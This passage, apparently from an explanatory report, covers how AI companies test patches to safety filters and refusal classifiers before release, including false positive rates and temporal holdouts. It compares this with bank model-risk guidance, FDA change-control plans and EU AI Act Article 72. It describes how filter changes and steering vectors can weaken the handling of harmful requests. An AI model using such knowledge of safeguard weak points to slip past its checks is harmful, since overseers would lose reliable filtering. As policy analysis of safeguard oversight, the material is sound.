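| Resetting a threshold after a model update, using a rule that has already passed | Recent benign prompts and stored attacks, scored with the new model |
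| A small increase in refusals that users can appeal | FPR on the latest month of benign prompts |
| An emergency block on an attack in progress | FPR on stored benign prompts, then release with an expiry date |

Steering vectors need broad testing because a vector meant to change a model's tone can also change how it handles harmful requests. A threshold reset can use the lighter test because the company has already tested the rule, and the main new risk comes from the updated model.

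A company without dated prompts can't run the full test on any of these patches. It can start storing dates and labels now, and release patches with short expiry dates until it has enough data to run the test.

### What existing rules ask for

US bank regulators come closest to asking for a temporal holdout. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out guidance that three agencies issued jointly in April 2026. It says that model testing "may include" out-of-time testing, the banking term for testing on data from another period. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the guidance recommends controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, which is similar to releasing a patch with an expiry date. It also recommends that banks evaluate the adjustments they make when customising a vendor's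 model.

The guidance is not mandatory. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a chatbot or a filter built on a generative model. The agencies plan to request information about how banks use such systems.

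The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical AI device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends setting pass criteria beforehand and comparing each modified device with both the original and the previous version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not release the change.

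FDA defines test data as independent of the training data and generally from different sites, but doesn't require them to be more recent. It does ask manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. These are recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised predetermined change control plan can face legal action, so it would have to carry out any temporal holdout included in the plan. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts for a plan: the planned changes, the methods for making and checking them, and an assessment of their impact.

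The EU AI Act's monitoring rules apply after release. Under *Article 72* (European Commission text, as amended up to 27 July 2026), providers of high-risk AI systems must be able to evaluate whether their systems continue to meet the Act's requirements. According to the law firm CMS, this means collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Such monitoring could reveal that a patch has backfired, but only after it has affected users.

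None of the bank guidance, FDA's recommendations on test data, or Article 72 requires a test on later data before release. AI laboratories can set stricter conditions in their voluntary safety frameworks, but they publish little that outsiders can use to judge individual filter changes. For example, Anthropic published no true positive rate when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. Sangfor's release rule is more explicit, but it covers only threats the company already knows about.
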